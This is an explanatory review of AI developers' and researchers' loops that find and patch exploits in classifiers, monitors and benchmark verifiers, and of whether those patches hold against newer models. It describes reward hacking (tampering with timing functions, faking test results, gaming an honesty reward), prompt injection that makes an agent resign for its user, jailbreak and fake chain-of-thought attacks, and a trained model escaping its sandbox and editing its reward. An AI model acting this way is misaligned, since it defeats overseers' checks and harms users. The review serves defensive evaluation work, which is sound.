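# Do guardrails built from one model's discovered exploits generalise to the next model's?

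## What is the discover-and-patch loop, and what would it mean for its patches to generalise?

A guardrail is an automated check around an AI model that blocks, flags or refuses to reward behaviour the developer does not want. Developers use the discover-and-patch loop to find a guardrail's weaknesses before others do. They have an AI model attack the guardrail, study each attack that works (an exploit), change the guardrail to stop it, and then attack again. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run versions of this loop on their products, and academic groups run it on the tests that score AI agents.

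The attacker in the loop is one particular model, and models go out of date within months. Patches generalise if they also stop exploits that this model never produced, and if they keep working when the attacking model or the model behind the guardrail is replaced.

Guardrails come in three main kinds. The first is a classifier, which sorts text into allowed and forbidden. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair that Anthropic built to stop its chatbot from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads the answer as the chatbot writes it and cuts the answer off once a harm score passes a threshold. A later version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), adds linear probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its text.

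A monitor watches an AI system at work and flags suspect behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to run such a monitor over the model's thinking, actions and network activity during hacking exercises. If the model goes outside the agreed scope, the monitor alerts a human and ends the exercise.

A verifier decides whether an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) has finished its task and earned the reward (a benchmark score or a training signal). In the benchmark KernelBench, agents write programs for graphics processors, and the verifier checks that the output is correct and measures the speed-up over a reference program. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, point out that this verifier measured time with an ordinary Python function, which the agent's own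 code could overwrite. An agent could therefore set the measured time to zero and get credit for an infinite speed-up, which is an example of reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task).

### One round of the loop

The round starts with a model that will carry out attacks. Most released chatbots refuse harmful requests, and many also refuse to write attacks. Sharma and colleagues got around this by using a helpful-only model, which its developer trained to be helpful but not to be harmless. When the target is a verifier, instructions can be enough. Zhong and colleagues told ordinary commercial models to earn the reward without solving the task. Both kinds of attacker are unrestricted in the sense that they search for exploits at full ability.

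When an attacker model refuses to generate attacks, it distorts the measurement of the target's robustness as well as hindering the search for exploits. In preliminary tests for *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) found that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to generate attacks. The target faces no attack on a turn when the attacker refuses, so it appears more robust than it is. Owiredu-Ashley trained an attacker specifically not to refuse, but it still did so three times, all in conversations with the same target, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

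Unrestricted attack models can be hard to find. *AutoRed* (2025), a method for generating attack prompts, needs an attack model with weak safety training. Its developers list as a limitation that such models may become scarce as safety training improves. This should be a bigger problem for outside researchers than for big developers, who can train their own. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) instead takes a model that has had safety training and trains it to attack effectively.

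Developers often give the attacker more information than a real adversary would have, hoping to make up for some of the ability that a future attacker will have and the current one lacks. For example, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker read the verifier's source code.

In Zhong and colleagues' loop, the attacker then gets up to three tries per round, and on later tries it also receives summaries of the earlier failures.

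An attempt that passes the guardrail may be an honest solution rather than an exploit. When Zhong and colleagues audited five benchmarks with attacking agents, 4,848 attempts passed the verifiers, and a language model acting as judge classed 75% of them as hacks. Without the judge, the developer would also have patched against the other quarter, which were honest work. An attack can also be invalid because it tampers with something that a realistic adversary could not reach. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) gives its attacker no reward for such attacks.

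The next step is to sort the confirmed exploits into families, each of which relies on the same underlying weakness. One task in the audit asked agents to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents cheated by installing empty packages with the right names, by running a dummy process that looked like the real one, and by replacing the query tool with a script that printed the expected answer. These are three families on a single task, and a patch against one leaves the other two open. For chatbots, Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* broadly divides remaining attacks into those that break a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and those that get the chatbot to disguise its answer. Many loops skip the explicit sorting and give the fixer one exploit at a time, which makes it harder to tell afterwards exactly what the patch covers.

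The patch depends on the guardrail. For a verifier, a second model edits the code or narrows the set of files the agent may submit for grading. For a classifier, the developer adds the new attacks to the training data. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a wider response to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. OpenAI uses newly found classes of attack as targets both for retraining the agent and for improving the monitors and other safeguards around it.

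Before keeping a patch, the developer has to check the benign pass rate, the share of legitimate attempts that the guardrail still accepts. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues tested each patch only against a stored reference solution. Before any clean-up, the final verifier blocked every held-out attack but also rejected every legitimate solution. The patches had disabled a standard function for loading custom code. The task instructions recommended that function, but the reference solution never used it, so testing against it didn't reveal the problem.

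Zeng and colleagues put each patch through three checks. A review rejects patches that weaken or hide the tests, a replay confirms that known good solutions still pass, and a fresh model then tries to solve the task with no hints. The fresh attempt can catch problems that the replay misses. On one task, a patch passed all 11 replays but rejected a new, valid solution because the patched rules blocked a file it needed.

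If the patch survives, the attacker tries to exploit the new version. This cycle repeated several times in a task that Zeng and colleagues drew from the astronomy library Astropy. The fixer first stopped the agent from submitting its own tests. The attacker then disabled the library function that the verifier used to compare answers. The fixer wrote a separate comparison function, the attacker overwrote it, and the fixer moved the comparison into the body of the tests. In later attacks, the attacker faked the answers for the test cases, skipped tests or made the program exit early, and the fixer made another repair each time.

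The loop stops when the attacker uses up its tries without a success, or when the budget runs out. In the first case, Zhong and colleagues label the task "robust against the current hacker", a claim limited to the attacker used in the loop.

### Four tests of carry-over

People use "generalise" to mean at least four things, and the KernelBench clock helps distinguish them. Suppose the developer has patched the verifier so that agents can no longer overwrite the timing function.

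One test of generalisation is whether a patch covers new instances of a known exploit family, such as an agent tampering with a different timing function from the one that prompted the patch.

Another test is whether patches stop exploits from new families. KernelBench computes the speed-up as the reference program's time divided by the agent's time, so an agent can raise it without tampering with the clock by slowing the reference program down. The attacker in Zhong and colleagues' loop did this and got a reported speed-up of 93,862 times, which protecting the clock would not have prevented.

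Another separate test is to let a different model attack the patched verifier however it likes. Its attempts will mix old exploits, variations on them and new families in unknown proportions. A single success rate doesn't show which kinds succeeded, so someone has to sort the successful attempts. Studies often change the attacker and the exploits at once. Zhong and colleagues, for instance, gave a stronger model written descriptions of exploits that other teams had published. A low success rate in that test suggests that the patches hold against the new attacker and exploits together, but if the rate were high, it would be hard to tell which of the two was responsible.

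The last test changes only the guarded model and keeps the attacks and the guardrail the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, took probes with a threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts and replaced the language model with an updated one, leaving the probes and threshold unchanged. In the worst of 18 cases, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, without any attack. Developers can easily miss this kind of failure because, as *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) observes, researchers usually evaluate such monitors on the model they built them for.

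"The next model" can mean a new attacker or a new target, and a patch can work well for one and badly for the other. With a verifier, the agent under test is also the attacker, so the next model is a stronger agent that may cheat in new ways. With a chatbot, the attacker is usually someone outside, and the next model may be a new chatbot behind an old classifier. A text-only classifier will score the same text the same way after the swap, but the new chatbot might decode a disguised request that the old one would have garbled.

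### Measuring it

The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define as the fraction of attacks judged successful. An ASR means little unless we know the attacker, its access to the guardrail and how many tries it had. It also depends on what is counted. Wallace and colleagues count a test case as broken if at least one attack on it succeeds. Zeng and colleagues count both attempts and tasks. When GPT-5.6-Sol attacked one set of unpatched verifiers without hints, 43.5% of individual attempts succeeded, and 68.6% of tasks were broken at least once in three attempts. The second figure would be about 82% if successes were spread evenly over the tasks, but they cluster on the easier ones. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two ASRs makes sense when both estimate comparable things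 and the measurements are valid, and that published comparisons often don't meet these conditions.

For one named attacker, the retained reduction is

R = 1 − ASR(after patching) / ASR(before patching).

R is 1 if the patches stop everything that used to work and 0 if they change nothing. It is negative if patching made things worse, and undefined for an attacker that never succeeded before patching.

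The generalisation gap compares two attackers on the same patched guardrail:

gap = ASR(next model) − ASR(model that supplied the exploits).

Suppose model A makes 100 attempts to exploit an unpatched verifier and 60 succeed, 40 by tampering with the clock and 20 by copying stored answers. The developer patches both weaknesses, and A then succeeds in only 3 of another 100 attempts. A later model, B, succeeds in 70 of 100 attempts against the original verifier. Of those successes, 30 use A's two tricks and 40 come from slowing the reference program, which A never tried. The patches stop 28 of the 30 exploits that use A's tricks, but none of the 40 that slow the reference program.

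| Attacker | ASR before | ASR after | Retained reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (supplied the exploits) | 60% | 3% | 0.95 |
| Model B (the next model) | 70% | 42% | 0.40 |

The gap is 39 percentage points, and the loop would not have revealed it. At a 3% success rate, three independent tries all fail about 91% of the time, so a loop that stops after three failures would probably have stopped and marked the task as robust. The table also favours the patches, since it assumes that B gives up whenever a patch blocks it. If B switches to slowing the reference program in half of the 28 blocked attempts and succeeds each time, its ASR rises to 56% and its retained reduction drops to 0.20.

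A gap alone doesn't prove that the patches were too narrow, because B may just be a better attacker. The gap needs to be read together with the retained reduction. If patching takes A from 10% to 1% and B from 90% to 9%, both have a retained reduction of 0.90, but there is still a gap of 8 points.

### Two expectations

Zhong and colleagues give reasons both for and against expecting defences to carry over to the next model. The hopeful argument is that defences "patch underlying vulnerabilities, not discovery methods", so a vulnerability closed after one model finds it is closed to every model. Similar exploits also recur across tasks and benchmarks, which supports this argument because it suggests there are far fewer weaknesses than exploits.

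Patches may block only the exploits that one attacker happened to find. Zhong and colleagues concede that their loop can patch only what its attacker discovers, and that the attacker's ability and budget limit what it finds. Wallace and colleagues similarly say that models trained on small collections of attacks "quickly overfit to the specific attack patterns" in the data and stay vulnerable to attackers who adapt. Zhong and colleagues argue that models of the same generation have similar repertoires of exploits, so an attacker is unlikely to miss what its peers would find. That seems plausible, but it is much less reassuring about the next generation, for which they recommend updating the attacker periodically.

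How well the patches generalise probably depends largely on what kind the loop tends to produce. For the KernelBench clock, Zhong and colleagues suggest either checking that the timing function is intact or moving the timing into a separate process that the agent cannot modify. The check stops the kinds of tampering its author anticipated, while the separate process prevents any model from tampering with the clock. If loops mostly produce fixes like the separate process, the retained reduction for the next model should be close to the figure for the model that supplied the exploits. If they mostly produce narrow checks, the reduction will be high for that model and low for its successors.

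## How do AI companies run the loop, and what have they measured?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described how they run the loop on their own systems, and OpenAI has published many attack success rates. Most of OpenAI's tests used the same attacker whose exploits it had used in training, so a low rate shows that the patches work against that attacker. Evidence that they generalise has to come from tests with people, outside benchmarks or separately built attackers, and there is much less of it.

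OpenAI often retrains the target model to patch it, as well as changing the checks around it. Many of its figures therefore measure how well a model resists attacks without a monitor or classifier. That isn't quite the same as testing a guardrail, but it raises the same question of whether defences built from one attacker's exploits help against another's.

### The Atlas browser agent

The agent in OpenAI's web browser, Atlas, can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. In December 2025, OpenAI described how it looks for prompt injections that work on this agent. It trained a language model to attack the agent using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever succeeds.

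Before the attacker commits to an injection, it can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the draft and try again. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's reasoning to outsiders, and it hopes this advantage will let its own attacker find exploits before they do.

In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI also reports that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) or in outside reports.

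When OpenAI retrains the agent, it prioritises the attacks that currently beat it, and it has shipped one retrained version to all Atlas users. OpenAI also uses records of successful attacks to improve the agent's safety instructions. It can add new techniques used by real attackers to the loop, which should make the patches less dependent on what one model finds.

The Atlas account doesn't give success rates from before and after patching, so we can't calculate a retained reduction even for the attacker in the loop. OpenAI also changed the agent and its surrounding safeguards in the same update, so even with an overall rate, it would be hard to tell which change had helped.

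### GPT-Red and self-play

Far more data is available on OpenAI's next attacker, GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues trained it by self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defending models learn at the same time. They started from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses to train a recent production model with reinforcement learning.

Each round of self-play starts with an ordinary task, such as searching the web or editing code, and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking private data. The attacker is usually allowed to alter only one tool response or a few unprivileged files. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. The attacker earns a reward if a valid attack succeeds, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its task.

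In the experiments behind this design, when Wallace and colleagues used a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. When they trained only the attacker, it became good at beating the defender it trained against but did worse against others. They also trained an early version of the attacker against nine fixed defenders and replayed the attacks that beat one defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always work. These exploits partly reflect the quirks of the model under attack, so a loop with only one target may collect exploits that matter little for the next model.

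The attacker's strength also affects which exploit families it finds. Early in training, the attacker used simple tricks, such as telling the defender to ignore its previous instructions. Later it found "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate the defender's private reasoning so that the defender treats the attacker's text as its own. If the loop had stopped early, the defenders would have had no examples of these attacks to learn from.

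Wallace and colleagues also tested attackers against defenders saved at different stages of self-play. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at beating every defender, so a defender trained against the attacker from its own stage was usually more vulnerable to later attackers. All the attackers and defenders came from one line of training, and the test covered one kind of task.

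OpenAI trained several of its released models on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors. Wallace and colleagues report that the finished GPT-Red still reliably broke OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-Red had trained against those models, an advantage that a new attacker might not have.

Defenders trained against an attacker that was also learning were more robust on held-out tests than defenders trained against a fixed attacker.

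### What the GPT-5.6 figures measure

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, which comes in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. The published results cover direct injections, in which a user's message tries to override the developer's instructions, and indirect injections, the kind OpenAI tested on Atlas.

| Test | Result | Who wrote the test attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol | The training attacker |
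| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | Success falls from 94.8% on GPT-5.1 to 4.1% on GPT-5.6 | A specialised attacker from the same project |
| Held-out indirect injections | GPT-5.6 resists between just over 50% and 89% | The training attacker |
| New attacks in the scenarios of a 2025 competition | Under 4% succeed against GPT-5.6 | The training attacker |
| OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark | Six times fewer failures than four months earlier | Not stated |
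| Attacks from the 2025 competition | None succeeds against GPT-5.6 | People |
| Tensor Trust, a dataset from an online game | GPT-5.6 does better than GPT-5.1 | An outside benchmark |

The sixfold drop is the headline figure on OpenAI's web page announcing GPT-Red. OpenAI doesn't say there who wrote the benchmark's attacks, but they probably came from its own attackers. Wallace and colleagues list six direct-injection benchmarks in their technical paper. Five contain attacks generated by GPT-Red, and the sixth is Tensor Trust. The comparison is with OpenAI's best production model from four months earlier, which had very likely trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. If so, the drop shows the benefit of further rounds with a stronger attacker, and the benefit of the whole loop is larger.

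The result for fake chain-of-thought attacks is what successful patching should produce. If we treat GPT-5.1 as the unpatched model, the retained reduction is 0.96. But OpenAI already knew about this family and could train against it, so the result is not evidence about families that GPT-Red never found.

The held-out indirect injections are a harder test. Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each domain and the entire domain of agentic coding. The success rate of these held-out attacks ranged from 11% to nearly half, compared with 0.05% for GPT-Red's direct injections. This comparison is imperfect because indirect injections may simply be harder to resist and some of the test attacks were chosen for their strength. Grading errors also keep some scores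 below 100%. But the results at least suggest that a model can score almost perfectly on familiar attacks and much worse on stronger attacks from the same source.

Wallace and colleagues say these sets hold out classes of successful attacks. But the splits they specify are by strength, dataset and domain, and a fake chain-of-thought attack could appear on both sides of any of them. The results therefore don't measure a success rate for an unseen exploit family.

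Wallace and colleagues also let GPT-Red write new attacks against GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a 2025 competition, which they had not used in training. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports average success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. GPT-Red could query the target and adjust its attacks, so this test was more demanding than a replay of old ones. The models ran without system-level safeguards, so a real attacker would presumably succeed less often. However, OpenAI had trained the models to resist GPT-Red.

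The human attacks from that competition came from outside the loop, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them once a person had corrected one grading error. This shows that a model can learn from GPT-Red's exploits to resist attacks that people wrote independently. But people wrote these attacks in 2025 against older models, so the result doesn't show how well the same people would do now if they could adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6.

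OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with the human red-teamers. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%. Both attacked GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had trained without GPT-Red, so the comparison doesn't measure whether the patches work. GPT-Red's higher success rate supports using it as a source of exploits, but doesn't show that it finds every exploit people do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red didn't consider.

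### The search for universal jailbreaks

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes another loop, aimed at jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. OpenAI looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. It used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated search, or about 80 years on a single chip.

It then tested the best jailbreak it had found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's ability. With the original safeguards switched on, the attacker solved 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the figure fell to 0%. The retained reduction is therefore 1, but this covers only a single attack that OpenAI had already studied. Even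 a narrow patch could pass this test, because the test includes no variations on the jailbreak.

OpenAI's policy is to reproduce each jailbreak that testers report, mitigate it and test again. Four private red-teaming organisations tested the safeguards for more than a month, with access to the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels. Before launch, OpenAI mitigated everything they found.

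The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, attacked the system over several rounds, and OpenAI improved it in response to the findings. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, and expects further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI gives no success rates for this work, and the institute had information that ordinary attackers lack. Even so, the institute's result is at least as informative as the 0% figure, because it comes from skilled outsiders repeatedly attacking a newly improved system.

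The training against prompt injection doesn't seem to have helped with jailbreaks either. In a test of long, adaptive jailbreak conversations, without the production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, though OpenAI treats this test as only a rough guide. Wallace and colleagues note that GPT-Red had done less training on jailbreaks, which probably explains the similar results. If so, the gains stayed close to the kinds of attack OpenAI had trained on.

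### The same loop one model later

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed in September and includes better tests of carry-over. One used a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, half of them from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Astra refused at high rates on the whole set, but this design measures carry-over only when the two halves are scored separately. OpenAI also used attackers that adapt over a conversation and were, by its account, quite different from those in training. Astra did better against them than earlier models had. Although OpenAI built these attackers too, they do test whether robustness extends to a different attacker.

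For prompt injection, we can compare an AI company's own measurement of the change from one model to the next with an outside measurement of the same change. Gray Swan, which tests AI systems for security weaknesses, ran 1,810 attacks selected from its red-teaming arena.

| Source of attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Retained reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red (success per attempt) | 3.77% | 0.21% | 0.94 |
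| Gray Swan (at least one success in 15 attempts) | 27.0% | 8.5% | 0.69 |

The improvement carried over to the outside attacks, but to a much smaller extent. Part of the difference could come from how each test counts success. If we crudely assume that Gray Swan's 15 attempts were independent, the rates per attempt are about 2.1% and 0.6%, and the retained reduction is 0.72, still well below 0.94. Both figures also include the effects of everything that changed between the two models, not just the loop, and Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with its safeguards on.

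GPT-5.6's perfect score on the 2025 human attacks was a poor guide to how it would do against newer ones. Gray Swan's attacks, from the first months of 2026, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in about a quarter of cases when given 15 attempts. The two results don't conflict, because the newer set covers more settings and allows repeated tries.

When OpenAI tested Astra for jailbreaks, it separated old attacks from new ones. Cybersecurity jailbreaks that testers had reported earlier no longer led to successful exploits on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Systematic variations on established jailbreaks also failed. Searches for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then mitigated those jailbreaks. This is roughly what we would expect if patches cover known families of jailbreaks and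 their variants but leave other families open. The results don't prove this, because Astra was also a different and generally more robust model, and some old jailbreaks might have failed without any patch.

Outside testers were less successful with Astra. Four private organisations looked for jailbreaks that unlocked forbidden help without damaging the model's abilities, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI estimates that one part of its own automated search took 200,000 GPU-hours. The estimate excludes the attackers' computing power, so we can't use it to tell whether OpenAI searched more or less intensively than it did for GPT-5.6.

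The stricter safeguards blocked more harmful requests, but also more legitimate ones. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of benign requests allowed through fell from 99% to 95.3%.

### Anthropic's training environments

Anthropic protects released models such as Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, but its most detailed recent account of finding and fixing exploits is about its training environments. A reinforcement learning environment combines a task with a verifier or another way of assigning reward. If a model can get the reward by cheating, training will teach it to cheat. This version of the loop needs no separate attacker because the model comes across the exploits during training. Automated monitors look for these exploits, and staff repair the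 environment.

Anthropic gives an example from February 2026, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. In environments with a reviewer, the model had learned to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, and it had started doing this even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to game a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments before resuming.

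By that spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. It rebuilt its review process and asked the staff responsible for each environment to test and repair it. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, and each flagged environment had to pass a new certification before returning to training.

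The 10% figure includes broken tasks and configuration errors as well as reward hacking, so the exploitable share was smaller by an unknown amount. It also counts only the problems that Anthropic detected. Anthropic says that its checks missed some flawed environments, and that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left those environments in training for longer. In the dismissed cases, the loop had discovered the flaw but no patch followed. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

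To see what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that models had hacked or that reviewers had found to be hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations. This is good evidence that unpatched environments are dangerous, but the experiment didn't test whether repaired ones will withstand a more capable model.

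### What the companies haven't reported

The most useful missing measurement is the success rate of an exploit family that the developer kept out of training entirely. OpenAI could measure this with the material it has, since it already sorts its direct injections into categories. It could train one version of a model with fake chain-of-thought attacks and one without, then test both on attacks of that kind. This would also avoid a weakness in comparing GPT-5.1, GPT-5.6 and Astra, which differ in much more than the attacks they trained on.

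OpenAI has shown that a later attacker can still break models it had already patched, but not how much of the protection remains. It hasn't published the success rates of GPT-Red's precursors against the same models, so we can't calculate the generalisation gap. OpenAI could measure the gap for GPT-5.6 by building a new version of GPT-Red from Astra, running it against the release version of GPT-5.6, and comparing its success rate with GPT-Red's. The self-play experiment suggests that the new version's success rate would be higher, but gives little idea of how much higher.

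The equivalent measurement for Anthropic's environments would be how often the next model hacks the ones that passed certification in April, counting repeats of old exploits separately from new ones. Anthropic reports no exploit rate for these environments before or after the repairs.

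## Do patches made with a weaker model hold against a stronger one?

Two academic experiments on verifiers, by Zhong and colleagues (June 2026) and Zeng and colleagues (October 2026), come closer to answering this than anything the companies have published. In both, a weaker model found the exploits and wrote the patches, then stronger models that hadn't been involved attacked the patched verifiers. The patches stopped most attacks by stronger models that couldn't see the verifier's code, but far fewer by those that could.

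All six members of the June team also worked on the October paper, so the second experiment develops the method of the first and isn't an independent replication.

Both experiments use KernelBench and Terminal Bench, in which agents must complete computing tasks, such as configuring a server, by typing commands. The October experiment also uses SETA, a large set of automatically generated tasks of the same kind.

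Many of these terminal tasks are easy to cheat on. The researchers told three leading models of early 2026 to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, without showing them the verifiers. The models succeeded on 409 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 in Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used version. Those figures come from the October paper. The June paper gives lower ones for the same audit, with 323 of 1,968 tasks overall and 13 of 89 in Terminal Bench 2.0. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) shows that the total of 1,968 counts 108 shared tasks twice. Zeng and colleagues don't explain why the number of hackable tasks rose, although both papers count the same 3,632 successful hacks.

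### The hacker, the fixer and the solver

In Zhong and colleagues' loop, a hacker attacks the verifier, a fixer patches it, and a solver checks each patch by attempting the task honestly.

Before the loop starts, the solver gets up to four attempts at the unpatched task, and the researchers drop any task it can't solve. The hacker then attacks, and when it succeeds, the fixer receives a record of the attack and a copy of the verifier. The fixer can change the tests and the environment they run in, but not the task instructions or the reference solution. If it judges that the hacker really solved the task, it can mark the attempt as legitimate instead of writing a patch. The loop ends after three such verdicts in a row.

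The loop keeps the patch if the solver passes. Otherwise, it discards the patch, and the fixer tries again on the same exploit with a record of what went wrong. Each task goes through up to ten rounds of attack and repair.

Gemini 3 Flash was both the hacker and the fixer throughout. It was also the solver on Terminal Bench, while KernelBench used the stored reference solution as the solver.

Flash had two advantages to make up for being weaker than the models it was defending against. One was that the hacker could read the verifier's code, though not change it, for the first eight rounds, whereas the stronger models in the final test could not read it. Reading the code helped the hacker find the trick of slowing down KernelBench's reference program. It used this trick successfully twice, but none of 49 attempts on that task without the code found it.

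The other advantage was a shared pool of fixes. When a fixer writes a patch that isn't specific to its own task, it can add the patch to the pool for other tasks' fixers to merge into their verifiers. A task that has just merged new patches must be tested with a real attack in the next round, so that it doesn't rely on untested fixes from other tasks.

A pool helps on KernelBench, for example, because all 100 tasks in the experiment use the same timing code. An agent that can tamper with the clock on one task can do it on all of them. Without a pool, 100 fixers would each have to find and repair the same weakness.

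The researchers examined the final verifier for one task, matrix multiplication, line by line. It saves its own copies of basic functions before loading the agent's program, so the program can't swap in false ones. It runs the reference program and the agent's program in separate processes. It also makes the graphics processor finish its queued work, which stops a program from hiding work outside the timed period. The matrix task had its own fixer, but all of the final code came from fixers working on 13 other tasks. Most of these defences don't depend on how a particular model tampers with the clock, so they should also work against a stronger one.

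### The June results

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 then attacked the verifiers without seeing the code and without hints about known exploits.

| Benchmark and attacker | ASR before | ASR after | Retained reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% | 1.00 |
| KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.2% | 16.7% | 0.57 |

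The KernelBench result is impressive, but it comes only from attacks on the matrix multiplication verifier, 49 by each model. The tasks share their checking code, which is a good reason to expect similar results on the others. But some known exploits depend on what the task calculates, and a test on matrix multiplication is a poor guide to those. For example, in some tasks that average an error over random data, an agent can return the expected average without computing anything.

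The researchers also generated the attacks only once and replayed them against every version of the verifier. They argue that this makes no difference, because an attacker that can't see the verifier and never learns whether it passed would have submitted the same programs. That is right for an attacker that gets one blind attempt. But a model in reinforcement learning gets a reward after each attempt, so if tampering with the clock stops earning reward, training will favour whatever still earns it. We can learn little from the zeros about that kind of attacker.

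At least one earlier version of the verifier also rejected every legitimate solution, as the final one did, so some of the low success rates earlier in the loop were misleading. To correct this, the researchers showed Flash a legitimate program that the final verifier rejected and asked for the smallest edit that would let it pass. They then applied the same edits to earlier versions. This correction matters for the Gemini 3.1 Pro results.

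| Round | ASR as patched | Benign pass rate as patched | ASR after relaxing | Benign pass rate after relaxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 61% | 98% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| 11 | 0% | 94% | 0% | 98% |
| 13 (final) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The relaxed round 5 verifier let through 61% of the attacks, not far below the 76% that succeeded before any patching. From round 8 on, the relaxed verifier blocked every attack and accepted almost all honest work, so the final attack success rate of zero is real. But someone had to notice the problem and intervene after the loop had finished.

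The loop briefly corrected itself in round 11, when the fixer tested the patches it had merged from the pool on an honest program of its own, found that the program failed, and narrowed the patch responsible. But a shared pool can also spread bad patches, and in the following rounds the fixer merged the broad version again from tasks whose fixers had not run such a test.

Terminal Bench is a harder case because its tasks have much less in common. The patches there removed a little over half of the successful attacks. The share of tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro broke at least once in three attempts fell less, from 55.8% to 30.3%, a retained reduction of 0.46. These figures include some attempts in which the model ignored its instructions and solved the task honestly. When the researchers used a language model to filter those out, they found that the patches cut the success rate per attempt from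 31.5% to 12.7%, a retained reduction of 0.60, so honest solutions don't explain the improvement. The patches did much less against exploits that people had devised and published, cutting the success rate from 50% to 39%.

Patching the verifier can't fix some of the remaining weaknesses. One task asks the agent to destroy a file by overwriting it several times. A file destroyed that way looks the same as one the agent only deleted when checked from inside the container where the tests run, so the task needs a different testing environment.

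### Separating the verifier from the agent

On Terminal Bench in June, the tests ran in the same container the agent had just worked in, so the agent could leave behind altered tools for the verifier to use. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, found that patches alone work poorly under such conditions. They ran a find-and-patch loop on ten benchmarks, using the same coding agent to find exploits and to patch them. One round of patches stopped nearly all the original exploits. But when they attacked again, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks, and Terminal Bench was still highly exploitable. Those four had better isolation to begin with, and three rounds of patching brought their share of hackable tasks below 10%.

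Zeng and colleagues therefore separated the verifier from the agent before starting the loop. They ran each task's reference solution in a disposable container, recorded which files it changed, and used that record to draw up a list of files. They copy only these files from the agent's container into a fresh one, where the verifier runs. The list is broad at first, and the fixer can shorten it later.

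KernelBench needs more than this, because the verifier has to run the agent's program to time it. Zeng and colleagues moved the timing into a separate process, the sturdier of the two repairs the June team had suggested for the clock.

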